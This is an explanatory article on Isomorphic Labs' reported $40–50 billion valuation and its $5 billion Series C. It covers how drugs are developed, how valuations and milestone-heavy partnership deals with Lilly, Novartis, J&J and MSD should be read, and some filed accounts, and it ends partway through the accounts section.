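# The Isomorphic Labs funding talks at a $40 billion valuation

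## Isomorphic Labs and how a new drug is developed

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it in 2021. On 8 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Isomorphic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion (Gonzalez, 2026, *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation*). On 17 November, the company announced a $5 billion funding round but did not disclose the valuation (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). The company had not yet tested any of its drugs in people.

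### From AlphaFold to a drug company

The company grew out of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in London in 2010. Google bought it four years later for a reported $650 million, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). DeepMind's best-known scientific work concerns proteins, the large molecules that carry out most of the chemistry in a living cell. A cell builds each protein as a chain of amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does and what can attach to it. Finding a single shape by experiment could take months or years, and for half a century biologists had looked for a way to compute it from the amino acid sequence alone.

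DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did this in 2020. When Isomorphic Labs (2021) announced its launch, Hassabis based his case for the new company on that result and described the predictions as accurate to the level of atoms. DeepMind also put its predicted structures in a free database, which more than 3 million researchers have since used. Hassabis and DeepMind's John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

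Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a drug designer needs to know both the protein's shape and how the drug fits it. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic released jointly in May 2024, predicts the combined structure of a protein with DNA, RNA or a drug-like molecule. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that "a structure prediction is not a medicine", because a medicine must also change what its target does, leave similar molecules alone and safely alter the course of a disease. The company is trying to meet these requirements with the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), an unreleased set of AI models for predicting how molecules behave and designing new ones.

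### Leaders and business model

*DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* (Kahn, 2021) described a for-profit venture that Hassabis would lead "in its initial phase". A few months later, the company's first management announcement called him acting chief executive. Five years on, he is chief executive without the "acting" title.

Sources differ on Hassabis's other post because they were written at different times. The December 2025 version of Isomorphic Labs' *Meet the people leading Iso* lists him as chief executive of Google DeepMind as well. That was correct until 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory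 day to day and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic. Jumper had also left DeepMind, for the AI developer Anthropic. He was not on Isomorphic's staff, but his departure has some relevance to the company because it has drawn on DeepMind's protein research from the beginning.

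Max Jaderberg has run Isomorphic's daily operations as president since 1 January 2026. He is a machine-learning researcher who joined DeepMind in 2014, when it acquired his image-recognition start-up, and he was a founding member of the Isomorphic team. His predecessor, Colin Murdoch, became an adviser. When it announced the change, Isomorphic Labs (2025) said it had over 300 staff across its London headquarters and offices in Lausanne, Switzerland, and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

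Several of the other leaders come from the drug industry. As of December 2025 the chief scientific officer was Miles Congreve, a co-inventor of the breast cancer drug ribociclib who has helped design 29 drugs that reached human testing. The chief medical officer, Ben Wolf, previously led clinical trials at Relay Therapeutics, a cancer drug company. Having a chief medical officer suggests that Isomorphic intends to do more than sell software.

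Isomorphic has two lines of business. In the first, it designs molecules for large drug companies, including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Such contracts usually combine a payment on signing, milestone payments if the work meets set goals, and a royalty, meaning a share of any later sales. The partner generally pays for the trials and keeps most of the profit.

In its second line of business, Isomorphic develops its own drugs, so far mainly for cancer and immune disease. It bears the cost and risk, and owns the resulting drugs. Murdoch told Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, that the company planned to take its candidates through early human trials and eventually license them to others. That would spare it the most expensive stage of testing. It is unclear whether the plan still holds. When Isomorphic Labs (2026)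 announced the November round, it said some of the money would go towards building its own clinical development operation, but it did not say at what stage it would license a drug to another company.

Hassabis said in November that the two lines together had more than 20 programmes under way. He told Bloomberg that the goal is a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 50 new drugs in 2024 from all companies combined.

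### Making a drug, step by step

Suppose some people with severe bowel inflammation carry a faulty version of an enzyme, KX1. The enzyme and the drug that follows are invented. The faulty KX1 is always active and keeps immune cells attacking the gut wall. A pill that blocked the faulty enzyme might help.

**Choosing the target.** Researchers first need reasons to think that blocking KX1 would treat the disease. They might compare patients' genes with those of healthy people, or switch the enzyme off in cells and in mice. They also need to know whether KX1 has a pocket, a hollow in its surface where a small molecule could lodge. Isomorphic's models are suited to finding pockets. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE can locate them from the amino acid sequence alone, including some that stay closed until a molecule opens them. It is harder to use a structure model to predict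 whether blocking KX1 would treat the disease, because even a perfect model of the enzyme's structure does not show whether it is causing the illness. The company says it will use part of the November money to model disease biology more broadly.

**Finding a molecule that binds.** The traditional method is to test a very large collection of existing compounds against the protein and see which ones bind. A compound that binds is called a hit. The KX1 team finds a hit, but it binds weakly. Occupying half of the enzyme takes a concentration of 10 micromolar, which is far too high for a pill. Isomorphic's models do this search on a computer. They predict how a proposed molecule would sit in the pocket and estimate its binding affinity, which is how strongly it binds. They can also propose molecules that are not in any existing collection. Jaderberg argues for designing molecules as well as screening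 them, because even a billion accurate predictions would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules.

**Improving the molecule.** Chemists then make variants of the hit, test them and repeat. The best early variant becomes the lead, and further rounds turn the lead into a candidate fit for human testing. Each change can fix one property and spoil another. The KX1 team's new molecule reaches half-occupancy at 5 nanomolar, a concentration 2,000 times lower than before, but it also blocks a sister enzyme in heart muscle. After the team fixes that, the liver destroys the drug within an hour, and several more rounds follow. Affinity predictions can reduce the number of variants that chemists have to make, since the team can rank them on a computer first, but people in laboratories still make and test the molecules. Isomorphic Labs' job advertisement *Research Leader / Senior Research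 Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London* describes computational work on target selection, hit-finding and the improvement of leads up to the choice of a candidate.

**Animal tests.** The team gives the candidate to animals, usually one rodent and one non-rodent species, to learn how the body absorbs and clears it and what dose is harmful. They use the results to set the first human dose.

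The company then asks a regulator for permission to start a trial, submitting its data and a trial plan. In the United States, the trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Isomorphic's most advanced programmes appear to be near this stage. Hassabis said in November that the company was on track with its regulatory submissions, but gave no new date for a first trial.

**Phases 1 to 3.** In Phase 1, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the KX1 drug, mainly so that doctors can check its safety and settle the dose. For many cancer drugs, the participants would be patients instead. In Phase 2, perhaps 200 people with the bowel disease take either the drug or a placebo, and the team gets its first real indication of whether the drug works. This is when the team would discover that KX1 was the wrong target. The molecule may block KX1 exactly as designed while the inflammation continues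 by some other route. Phase 3 repeats the comparison in a much larger group, often more than a thousand patients in several countries, to measure the benefit and catch less common side effects.

**Approval.** The company submits all this evidence, along with proof that it can make the drug consistently. The regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

A widely used estimate of time and cost comes from a team at Eli Lilly, now one of Isomorphic's partners. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) combines industry benchmarks with Lilly's own records. The figures are old and inflation has raised costs since, but the paper splits the process into steps, which most later estimates do not.

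| Step | Years | Cost of one project ($ million) | What Isomorphic's models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | not counted | not counted | Find pockets |
| Target to hit | 1 | 1 | Predict fit, propose molecules |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 2.5 | Rank variants by binding strength |
| Lead to candidate | 2 | 10 | Rank and redesign variants |
| Animal and other preclinical tests | 1 | 5 | No direct role |
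| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 15 | No direct role |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 40 | No direct role |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 150 | No direct role |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 40 | No direct role |

The steps add up to 13.5 years and about $264 million for a drug that succeeds at every one. Most projects fail, though, and the successful ones have to pay for them. Including failures, Paul and colleagues estimated $873 million per launched drug. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up, raised the figure to about $1.8 billion. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) used confidential data from ten companies and reached $2.6 billion on the same basis. Estimates vary a lot with the sample of drugs and the assumed cost of capital, so it isn't sensible to be much more precise than "one to three billion dollars".

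The three steps where Isomorphic's models are mostly used take 4.5 years and account for only about 5% of the cost of a single successful project. Their share rises to 25% of spending once failures are counted, and to 38% with the cost of capital, because a company must start many projects to get one drug and waits longest for a return on the earliest money. Still, on these figures, a new drug would need another nine years even if design became instant and free. It would be worth more to design molecules that are less likely to fail in Phase 2 or Phase 3, after most of the money has been spent. Murdoch claimed the technology offers speed, lower cost and better odds of success. Laboratory work can provide evidence for the first two within a few years, but only human trials can test the third.

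### How selling a part puts a price on the whole

A company with no product on the market needs outside money to get through those years. A private company raises it by selling new shares in successive rounds, which investors label Series A, Series B and so on. The November round was Isomorphic's Series C.

Each round implies a price for the entire company. Take a firm with 90 million shares that sells 10 million new ones at $50 each. The buyers pay $500 million and own a tenth of the enlarged firm. At that price all 100 million shares together come to $5 billion, which is the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $4.5 billion, which is what the buyers' price implies for the business as it stood before they arrived. In general:

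- post-money valuation = new money ÷ fraction of the company the new money buys
- pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money

News reports often quote a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money, and in a large round the difference is substantial. If investors put in $5 billion at $40 billion pre-money, they get 11.1% of a company valued at $45 billion. At $40 billion post-money, they get 12.5%, and the existing business is valued at $35 billion.

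A $40 billion valuation in such a deal is the price per share that a few investors agree to pay for a small stake, multiplied by the company's total number of shares. New investors in private companies often receive extra protection, such as the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company at a low price. Shares with that right are worth more than shares without it, so applying their price to every share can overstate the company's value. Private shares also have no daily market, so investors who doubt the valuation can't push it down by selling. The valuation stands until the next funding round, a stock exchange listing or a sale of the company.

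## The reported talks and the round that followed

Isomorphic has never published a valuation. Both reported figures, $40 billion and $50 billion, come from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources. The company has confirmed the size of the November round and named its main investors, but has not confirmed the valuation.

### From the October report to the November announcement

Bloomberg published its first report on 8 October. Its sources said that the talks were at an early stage, that the valuation would be at least $40 billion and might reach $50 billion, and that the details could still change. Isomorphic did not reply to a request for comment, according to 董's Chinese-language account of the report, *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*. Deutscher (2026), in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*, pointed out that Bloomberg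 gave neither the size of the deal nor the likely investors. Headlines at other outlets gave only one end of the valuation range, with Gonzalez using $40 billion and Deutscher "up to $50B".

On 4 November Bloomberg, again citing unnamed people, reported that Isomorphic was now in talks to raise about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion, the top of the October range. Dina (2026) relayed the report the next day in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, noting that The Next Web, the technology news site that ran the article, had not verified it. On 2 November Jaderberg had told a London conference that the company was in its "first innings", with all of its drug work still preclinical.

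Isomorphic announced the $5 billion Series C on 17 November. It said that two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, had co-led the round and that investors had offered more money than the company accepted. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Reuters reported that Isomorphic declined to disclose the valuation. Articles about the completed round often repeat the $50 billion figure from the 4 November report.

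Bloomberg's sources have a good record on this company. On 8 May, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that Isomorphic was close to raising more than $2 billion, with the New York venture firm Thrive Capital leading and Alphabet taking part. Four days later, the company announced that it had raised $2.1 billion from a group led by Thrive that included Alphabet. Bloomberg's sources were also right about the $5 billion in November.

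Nobody outside the deals has been able to check them on a valuation, though. People close enough to a deal to know its size usually also know its price, so $50 billion is probably near the figure the parties were discussing on 4 November. But the price could have changed before they signed, and some people who talk to reporters during a funding round may benefit from a high published figure.

### Three rounds in under twenty months

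The Series C was Isomorphic's third external funding round. Isomorphic Labs (2025) described the $600 million it raised in March 2025 as its first. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the second, the $2.1 billion Series B, in May 2026.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Other named investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV | Undisclosed |
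| Series B | 12 May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Undisclosed |
| Series C | 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund | Undisclosed; about $50 billion according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

The three rounds add up to $7.7 billion. Some of that is Alphabet's own money, because Alphabet bought shares in every round and GV and CapitalG are its investment funds. Isomorphic accurately listed CapitalG among the new investors in the Series B, but this makes the round sound more external than it was. Alphabet provided "a large part" of that round, according to earlier reporting relayed by 董. The amount from outside the Alphabet group is therefore well short of $7.7 billion, though the company has not published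 a breakdown.

Three of the outside investors are government-backed. MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor, Temasek belongs to the Singaporean state, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund invests for the British government. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture firm, joined in November with "several other new investors" whom Isomorphic did not name.

These are very large sums for a company at this stage. BioSpace ranked the Series B as the second-largest funding round in biotechnology history, after the $3 billion Altos Labs launched with in 2022. The Series C was larger than both. At the time of the Series B, Isomorphic had not publicly identified any molecule in its pipeline.

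### What the money is for

In March 2025 the company said it would spend the $600 million on its design models, hiring, and taking its own drugs into clinical development. Its plans for the Series B were much the same, and included hiring clinical specialists. Garfinkle (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, asked Hassabis what the money could speed up, and he first named computing power. He said that Isomorphic needs less of it than a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence, but that having more would let it run more experiments.

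The November plans are broader. Besides the disease models and the clinical operation, Isomorphic Labs said it would build up a network of partners to study how diseases work, along with "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering. It did not explain what that infrastructure would include. It might include automated laboratories, since Hassabis had told Garfinkle that the company would build them at some point but wanted to get the timing right.

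Dina reported that Hassabis also told Bloomberg the money would take Isomorphic beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics. The company had been saying since March 2025 that its models worked for several kinds of drug. The new money will presumably pay for using them in biologic programmes.

Isomorphic has not broken down any of the three sums into computing, staff and trials. A rough calculation from Paul and colleagues' cost estimates suggests that taking 20 projects from choosing a target to the end of Phase 2 would cost about $1.5 billion, even if none failed. Doubling that for inflation gives $3 billion, and partners would pay for some of the trials. Isomorphic also had whatever remained of the $2.1 billion from May. So $5 billion looks like more than its current programmes need before Phase 3, which fits Hassabis's stated aim of building a platform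 for many more drugs.

### How much of the company Alphabet owns

Nobody has published Alphabet's stake. Hassabis declined to disclose the stake or the valuation at the time of the Series B.

The British company register narrows down the size of Alphabet's stake a little. A UK company has to register anyone who holds more than a quarter of its shares or votes, or who controls it in certain other ways. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary of the register's data, listed Alphabet as the only registered controller in December 2025, nine months after the first outside round. An ownership filing from February 2025 listed a single shareholder, but no outsider had invested by then. In May 2026, The Daily Upside's *AI Drug Designer Isomorphic Details Lofty Plans for $2.1B in New Funding* still called Isomorphic an Alphabet subsidiary, which normally means that the parent holds most of the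 votes or can appoint most of the board. So Alphabet probably had a majority in May, but its stake could have been 55% or 90%.

Each new round shrinks the stake of any owner who doesn't buy enough of the new shares. Suppose Alphabet owned 70% (an invented figure) before the Series C, and the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company. If Alphabet had bought none of them, its stake would have fallen to 63%. To stay at 70%, it would have had to buy 70% of the new shares, or $3.5 billion of the $5 billion. Isomorphic described Alphabet's investment in November as "significant" but gave no amount.

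Alphabet may not own Isomorphic Labs indefinitely. In May, Hassabis told Bloomberg that a full separation was "definitely one of the options", Quartz (2026) reported. Alphabet has also raised outside money for other subsidiaries while keeping them in the group. Waymo, its self-driving car company, raised $16 billion earlier in 2026.

The company register might eventually show the price investors paid. When a British company issues shares, it has a month to file a return giving the number of new shares, the price paid for each and the total number of shares in existence. Multiplying the price by the total gives the post-money valuation. Isomorphic Labs Limited filed such a return for shares it issued on 31 March 2025, the day it announced its first outside round, and another for shares it issued on 31 August 2025, when it announced no round. The second issue may mean that investors buy shares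 in a parent company, which then passes money to the London business. In that case the London company's returns would show what the parent paid, and outsiders could not work out the investors' price from them.

### What share $5 billion buys

It is unclear whether the $50 billion valuation in Bloomberg's November report includes the $5 billion of new cash. If it does (a post-money valuation), the deal valued the company at $45 billion before the investment, and the buyers received $5 billion ÷ $50 billion, or 10% of the company. If it does not (a pre-money valuation), the deal valued the company at $50 billion before the investment and $55 billion after it, and the buyers received $5 billion ÷ $55 billion, or about 9.1%.

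At a $40 billion valuation, the bottom of the October range, the Series C investors would have received at most 12.5% of the company. Across all the reported valuations, their stake is therefore between about 9% and 12.5%.

The valuation's rise is harder to measure because neither earlier round has a reported valuation. GZERO Media's *Meet Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that aims to cure you* noted the missing figure in March 2025, and Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) did so in May. 董 described the October figures as a sharp increase on the previous round, which is very likely true, but the size of the increase depends on the stake the Series B investors got for their $2.1 billion. If they got 10%, the company was worth $21 billion in May. If they got 20%, it was worth $10.5 billion. A post-money valuation of $50 billion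 in November would be 2.4 times the first figure and 4.8 times the second, and no public evidence favours either.

### How much weight a private price can bear

In a typical round, the lead investor negotiates the price and the others decide whether to accept it. Thrive Capital led Isomorphic's first two rounds. Hassabis chose to return to Thrive for the Series B, telling Bloomberg that "we didn't want to spend months road-showing", or pitching the company to one investor after another. That saved time, but it also gave fewer investors a chance to compete over the price.

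The Series C is better evidence in this respect because Greenoaks and Sequoia, which led it, had no announced stake in the company. Thrive, Alphabet, GV and CapitalG all owned shares by November, and existing owners have mixed motives when a company sells new ones. A high price makes the new shares more expensive for them, but it also raises the value of the shares they already hold, which an investment fund reports to its own backers. Greenoaks and Sequoia had good reason to want a low price, and they invested anyway, presumably after seeing data that the company has not published.

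Isomorphic has not disclosed how much of the $5 billion came from the two firms. They might have supplied most of it or only a small part, with Alphabet and the other existing owners making up the rest. It is also unclear how many other firms offered to lead, and at what price.

The list of investors is also a little unusual for a drug company. It names no firm that invests only in health care and none of Isomorphic's pharmaceutical partners, although some partners could be among the unnamed investors. Zercher, a commentator, told BioSpace in May that rounds like Isomorphic's "give tech capital a place to go in biotech". Other biotechnology investors had become more cautious over the previous year and moved their money towards drugs in later stages of testing. The price may therefore reflect how technology investors value an AI company more than how drug investors would value an untested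 pipeline. The technology investors could still be right, but they would probably be less practised at judging the risks of clinical trials.

Isomorphic has not said whether the terms of its new investors' shares let them take their money back first in a sale. Suppose the Series C investors paid $5 billion for 10% of the company with that right, and no earlier investor has it. If the company later sold for $10 billion, their 10% would ordinarily bring in $1 billion, but they could take back their $5 billion instead, leaving $5 billion for the owners of the other 90%. Each Series C share would then be worth nine times as much as an ordinary one.

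In this example, the new investors get all their money back at any sale price above $5 billion, and they gain from giving up this protection only if the company sells for more than $50 billion. They could reasonably pay a price that implies a $50 billion valuation while believing the company was worth much less. A stock exchange listing would often remove the gap between the two kinds of share, because companies usually convert protected shares into ordinary ones when they list.

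### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Stock-market investors were marking down AI companies while Isomorphic was completing its round. On 5 November, the day after Bloomberg reported the $50 billion figure, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. calculated that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

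Isomorphic still raised the full $5 billion, which is reasonable evidence that its investors remained willing to invest, but weaker evidence about the price. They may have agreed on terms before 5 November, since lawyers often need several weeks to turn an agreed price into a signed deal. The only reported valuation dates from the day before the fall. The company's announcement gave no valuation, so it would not have revealed a discount negotiated after that. The oversubscription shows only that investors wanted more than $5 billion of shares at the undisclosed final price, and Isomorphic did not say how much more.

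Some of the worries behind the fall apply less to Isomorphic than to the companies whose shares dropped. It does not build chips or rent out data centres, and it needs little computing power compared with the largest AI developers. Turmoil in November at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also worried some of the companies that depend on it. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", according to Dina. A long slump could still hurt Isomorphic by making investors less willing to fund another round or by lowering the price it could get in a stock exchange listing.

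The round is also weak evidence of demand for AI drug companies in general. Drug discovery start-ups raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, according to Quartz figures in *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026). If that total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds for the year, they make up about 31% of it.

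## What contracts and company accounts show

Drug companies, as well as investors, have put a price on Isomorphic's work. Four large ones have hired it to design molecules, and they employ chemists who can make and test them. The terms they agreed to, where public, are evidence of what experienced buyers will pay for the company's technology. The annual accounts filed by its London business add some information about what the work costs.

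### The partnerships from 2024 to 2026

Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships on 7 January 2024. Under the agreement with Eli Lilly, it looks for small molecules against several undisclosed targets. Lilly would pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). It would also pay royalties at a rate that rises with sales, up to "low double digits".

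The Novartis agreement covers small molecules against three undisclosed targets. In a separate release the same day, Isomorphic Labs (2024) put the upfront payment at $37.5 million and the milestones at up to $1.2 billion, with royalties from mid-single to low double-digit percentages. If split evenly across the three targets, the payments come to $12.5 million upfront and up to $400 million in milestones for each. Novartis also agreed to pay some of the research costs. Isomorphic is to find the molecules in both deals, but the releases do not specify who runs the laboratory tests. Both deals involve targets that are hard to drug, and Endpoints News reported that Hassabis called them "lighthouse partnerships".

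In February 2025, thirteen months after the first Novartis deal, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that the two companies would add up to three research programmes "on the same financial terms". It did not state a new sum. If the terms apply to each programme separately, which is a guess, three more would bring another $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones.

Johnson & Johnson became the third partner in January 2026. This agreement also covers several targets, and it includes biologics as well as small molecules. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that it makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes the programmes forward. The companies disclosed neither the financial terms nor the diseases involved, according to pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*.

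MSD, the American company known as Merck in the United States and Canada, signed an agreement with Isomorphic on 19 November 2026, two days after Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round. The agreement covers small molecules against a single cancer target. MSD supplies data for the design engine, and Isomorphic designs the molecules. MSD handles preclinical work, human trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). MSD pays Isomorphic an undisclosed sum upfront, followed by milestone payments and tiered royalties.

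| Partner | Announced | Targets | Type of drug | Upfront | Maximum milestones | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Several | Small molecules | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Three | Small molecules | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |
| Novartis expansion | February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | Not stated | Same terms as 2024 | Same terms as 2024 | Same terms as 2024 |
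| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several | Small molecules and biologics | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MSD | November 2026 | One, in cancer | Small molecules | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tiered, rates undisclosed |

Under the MSD contract, Isomorphic may choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. It mentioned no such option when it announced the Lilly and Novartis deals. The option could be valuable if Isomorphic can wait for early results before deciding, but the deadline for using it is not public. With $5 billion of new money, the company could afford to use it.

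### Why the $3 billion total is a ceiling

Isomorphic Labs (2024) said its first two partnerships could be worth "nearly $3 billion", excluding royalties. The upfront payments and maximum milestones add up to $2.98 billion, but only $82.5 million of that, or 2.8%, was payable for signing. Pharmaphorum later wrote that Lilly and Novartis had "pledged almost $3 billion", which made the commitment sound much firmer than it is.

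The other $2.9 billion depends on events that are mostly years away. A partner typically owes one payment when the team chooses a drug candidate, others as the candidate enters each phase of human testing, and a larger one on approval. The largest payments often depend on annual sales passing set levels. To collect the full amount, Isomorphic would need every programme to produce an approved drug, and those drugs would probably have to sell very well. Partners can also usually drop a programme for reasons unrelated to the quality of the molecule, such as a change of strategy or a rival reaching the market first.

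Fierce Biotech's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic stacks two new deals with Lilly, Novartis worth nearly $3B* calls the Novartis milestones "biobucks", the industry's term for these conditional sums. Large milestone totals seem to be common in such contracts, so the small upfront share is not a sign that Lilly and Novartis had unusual doubts about Isomorphic. In December 2025, Novartis agreed to pay another British company, Relation Therapeutics, $55 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones, according to Bloomberg's *Novartis Strikes Deal With UK Biotech for Up To $1.7 Billion* (2025). The upfront share was 3.1%, although Relation does different work from Isomorphic, using AI to find drug targets.

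Royalties would come on top of the $3 billion and have no stated limit, so that figure is the maximum for upfront and milestone payments alone. Even if Lilly and Novartis paid all of it now, it would equal only 7.5% of the reported $40 billion valuation.

### What the milestones might be worth

A common way to value a conditional payment is to multiply it by the chance of receiving it. A $10 million payment with a 35% chance is worth $3.5 million on average. Neither Lilly nor Novartis has published a milestone schedule, so the one below is invented. It divides the $400 million available for one Novartis target into seven payments and uses rough odds for an ordinary drug project. Each percentage is the chance, at signing, that the project reaches that milestone. The years up to approval follow Paul and colleagues' estimates of how long each step takes.

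| Milestone | Payment ($ million) | Years after signing | Chance of reaching it | Payment × chance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chooses a drug candidate | 5 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Phase 1 begins | 10 | 5.5 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Phase 2 begins | 15 | 7 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Phase 3 begins | 30 | 9.5 | 8% | 2.4 |
| Regulator approves the drug | 90 | 13.5 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Annual sales pass $1 billion | 100 | 17 | 2% | 2.0 |
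| Annual sales pass $2 billion | 150 | 19 | 1% | 1.5 |
| Total | 400 | | | 19.4 |

Weighting reduces the $400 million per target to $19.4 million. For three targets, the weighted total is about $58 million, compared with a headline figure of $1.2 billion and $37.5 million paid on signing. Sales milestones make up well over half of the headline figure but add only $3.5 million per target to the weighted total.

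The wait reduces the value further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $19.4 million is worth about $8 million on the day of signing, or $24 million for three targets. On these assumptions, the upfront payment is worth more than all the milestones together. If the same proportions apply to both 2024 deals, their $2.9 billion of milestones is worth about $59 million, compared with $82.5 million in upfront cash.

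Isomorphic would argue that its molecules have better odds than an ordinary project's. Doubling every probability in the table, which makes reaching a drug candidate certain, raises the weighted total for three targets to $116 million before any reduction for delay, still less than a tenth of the headline figure. The payment schedule could matter more than the odds. Moving $50 million from the last sales milestone to the choice of a candidate would raise the weighted value of one target from $19.4 million to $43.9 million. Outsiders can't calculate the contracts' value without the schedule, but only a very unusual one would bring that value near $3 billion.

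### What the drug companies are buying

The upfront payments look less generous compared with the cost of the work. Paul and colleagues put the cost of taking one project from a chosen target to a drug candidate at $13.5 million, not adjusted for later inflation. Novartis paid Isomorphic $12.5 million per target plus some research costs. It therefore seems to have paid roughly what ordinary discovery work would cost, with most of the reward for success left to milestones and royalties. A buyer could accept those terms even if it thought the technology was only somewhat better than its own.

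The best evidence in the contracts is that Novartis asked for more programmes in February 2025, when it had a year of results that nobody outside the two companies could see. Fiona Marshall, its president of biomedical research, said that Novartis had deliberately chosen "particularly challenging targets" for the first programmes, and that Isomorphic had explored kinds of molecule that traditional methods could not reach. Her comments appeared in Isomorphic's press release, but Novartis backed them with a larger contract. It is less clear why the terms did not change. Isomorphic may not yet have produced results that would justify a higher price, or the original contract may have fixed the price of any extra programmes.

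Lilly has not announced an expansion, although Isomorphic still listed the partnership on its website in November 2026. The Johnson & Johnson and MSD partnerships are too recent for either company to have had much time to expand them. The list of partners is also biased, because companies publicise new agreements but often end old ones quietly. Press releases would therefore not necessarily reveal whether a partner had dropped one of its programmes.

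The difficulty of the targets also makes the deals harder to interpret. Rebecca Paul, who works on medicinal drug design at Isomorphic, says in Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* that some targets have occupied exceptional scientists "for 10 years or more". A good molecule against one of those would be impressive. But a drug company risks little by handing over a target its own chemists have already failed on, and it may pay for work with a lower chance of success than it would accept on an easier problem. MSD has a further reason to try many approaches at once. Its cancer drug Keytruda brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the drug's patents will expire, as Robinson (2026) pointed out in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*.

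None of these contracts shows that the molecules work. When Isomorphic announced the Novartis expansion, it mentioned "progress" but did not report reaching a milestone, naming a candidate or preparing a trial. In its November 2026 funding announcement, it mentioned positive preclinical results with partners but gave no data. A milestone payment would be stronger evidence, because a partner would have to judge that the work had met a standard set in advance. Even then, credit might be hard to assign, because MSD is contributing its own data and drug discovery experience, and either could contribute a good deal to a successful molecule.

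It is also unclear how much profit Isomorphic would keep from a successful drug. Suppose a partner pays 6% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 9% on the next $500 million and 12% on anything above that. These rates are invented but fit the range in the Novartis deal. On sales of $1.5 billion, Isomorphic would receive $30 million, $45 million and $60 million from the three tiers, a total of $135 million, or 9% of sales. Most of that would be profit, because the partner would keep the other 91% and pay for the trials, manufacturing and selling. Isomorphic would presumably keep a larger share from drugs it develops itself, but it has not announced a licence for one, so there is no contract from which to estimate that share.

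### The filed accounts

British companies also file annual accounts with Companies House, the company register. The accounts of Isomorphic Labs Limited, the London business, give some idea of how large the operation was before it had outside investors.

| Year | Revenue | Research spending | Loss after tax | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | £12 million | £17 million | 43 |
| 2023 | None | £49 million | £60 million | 71 |
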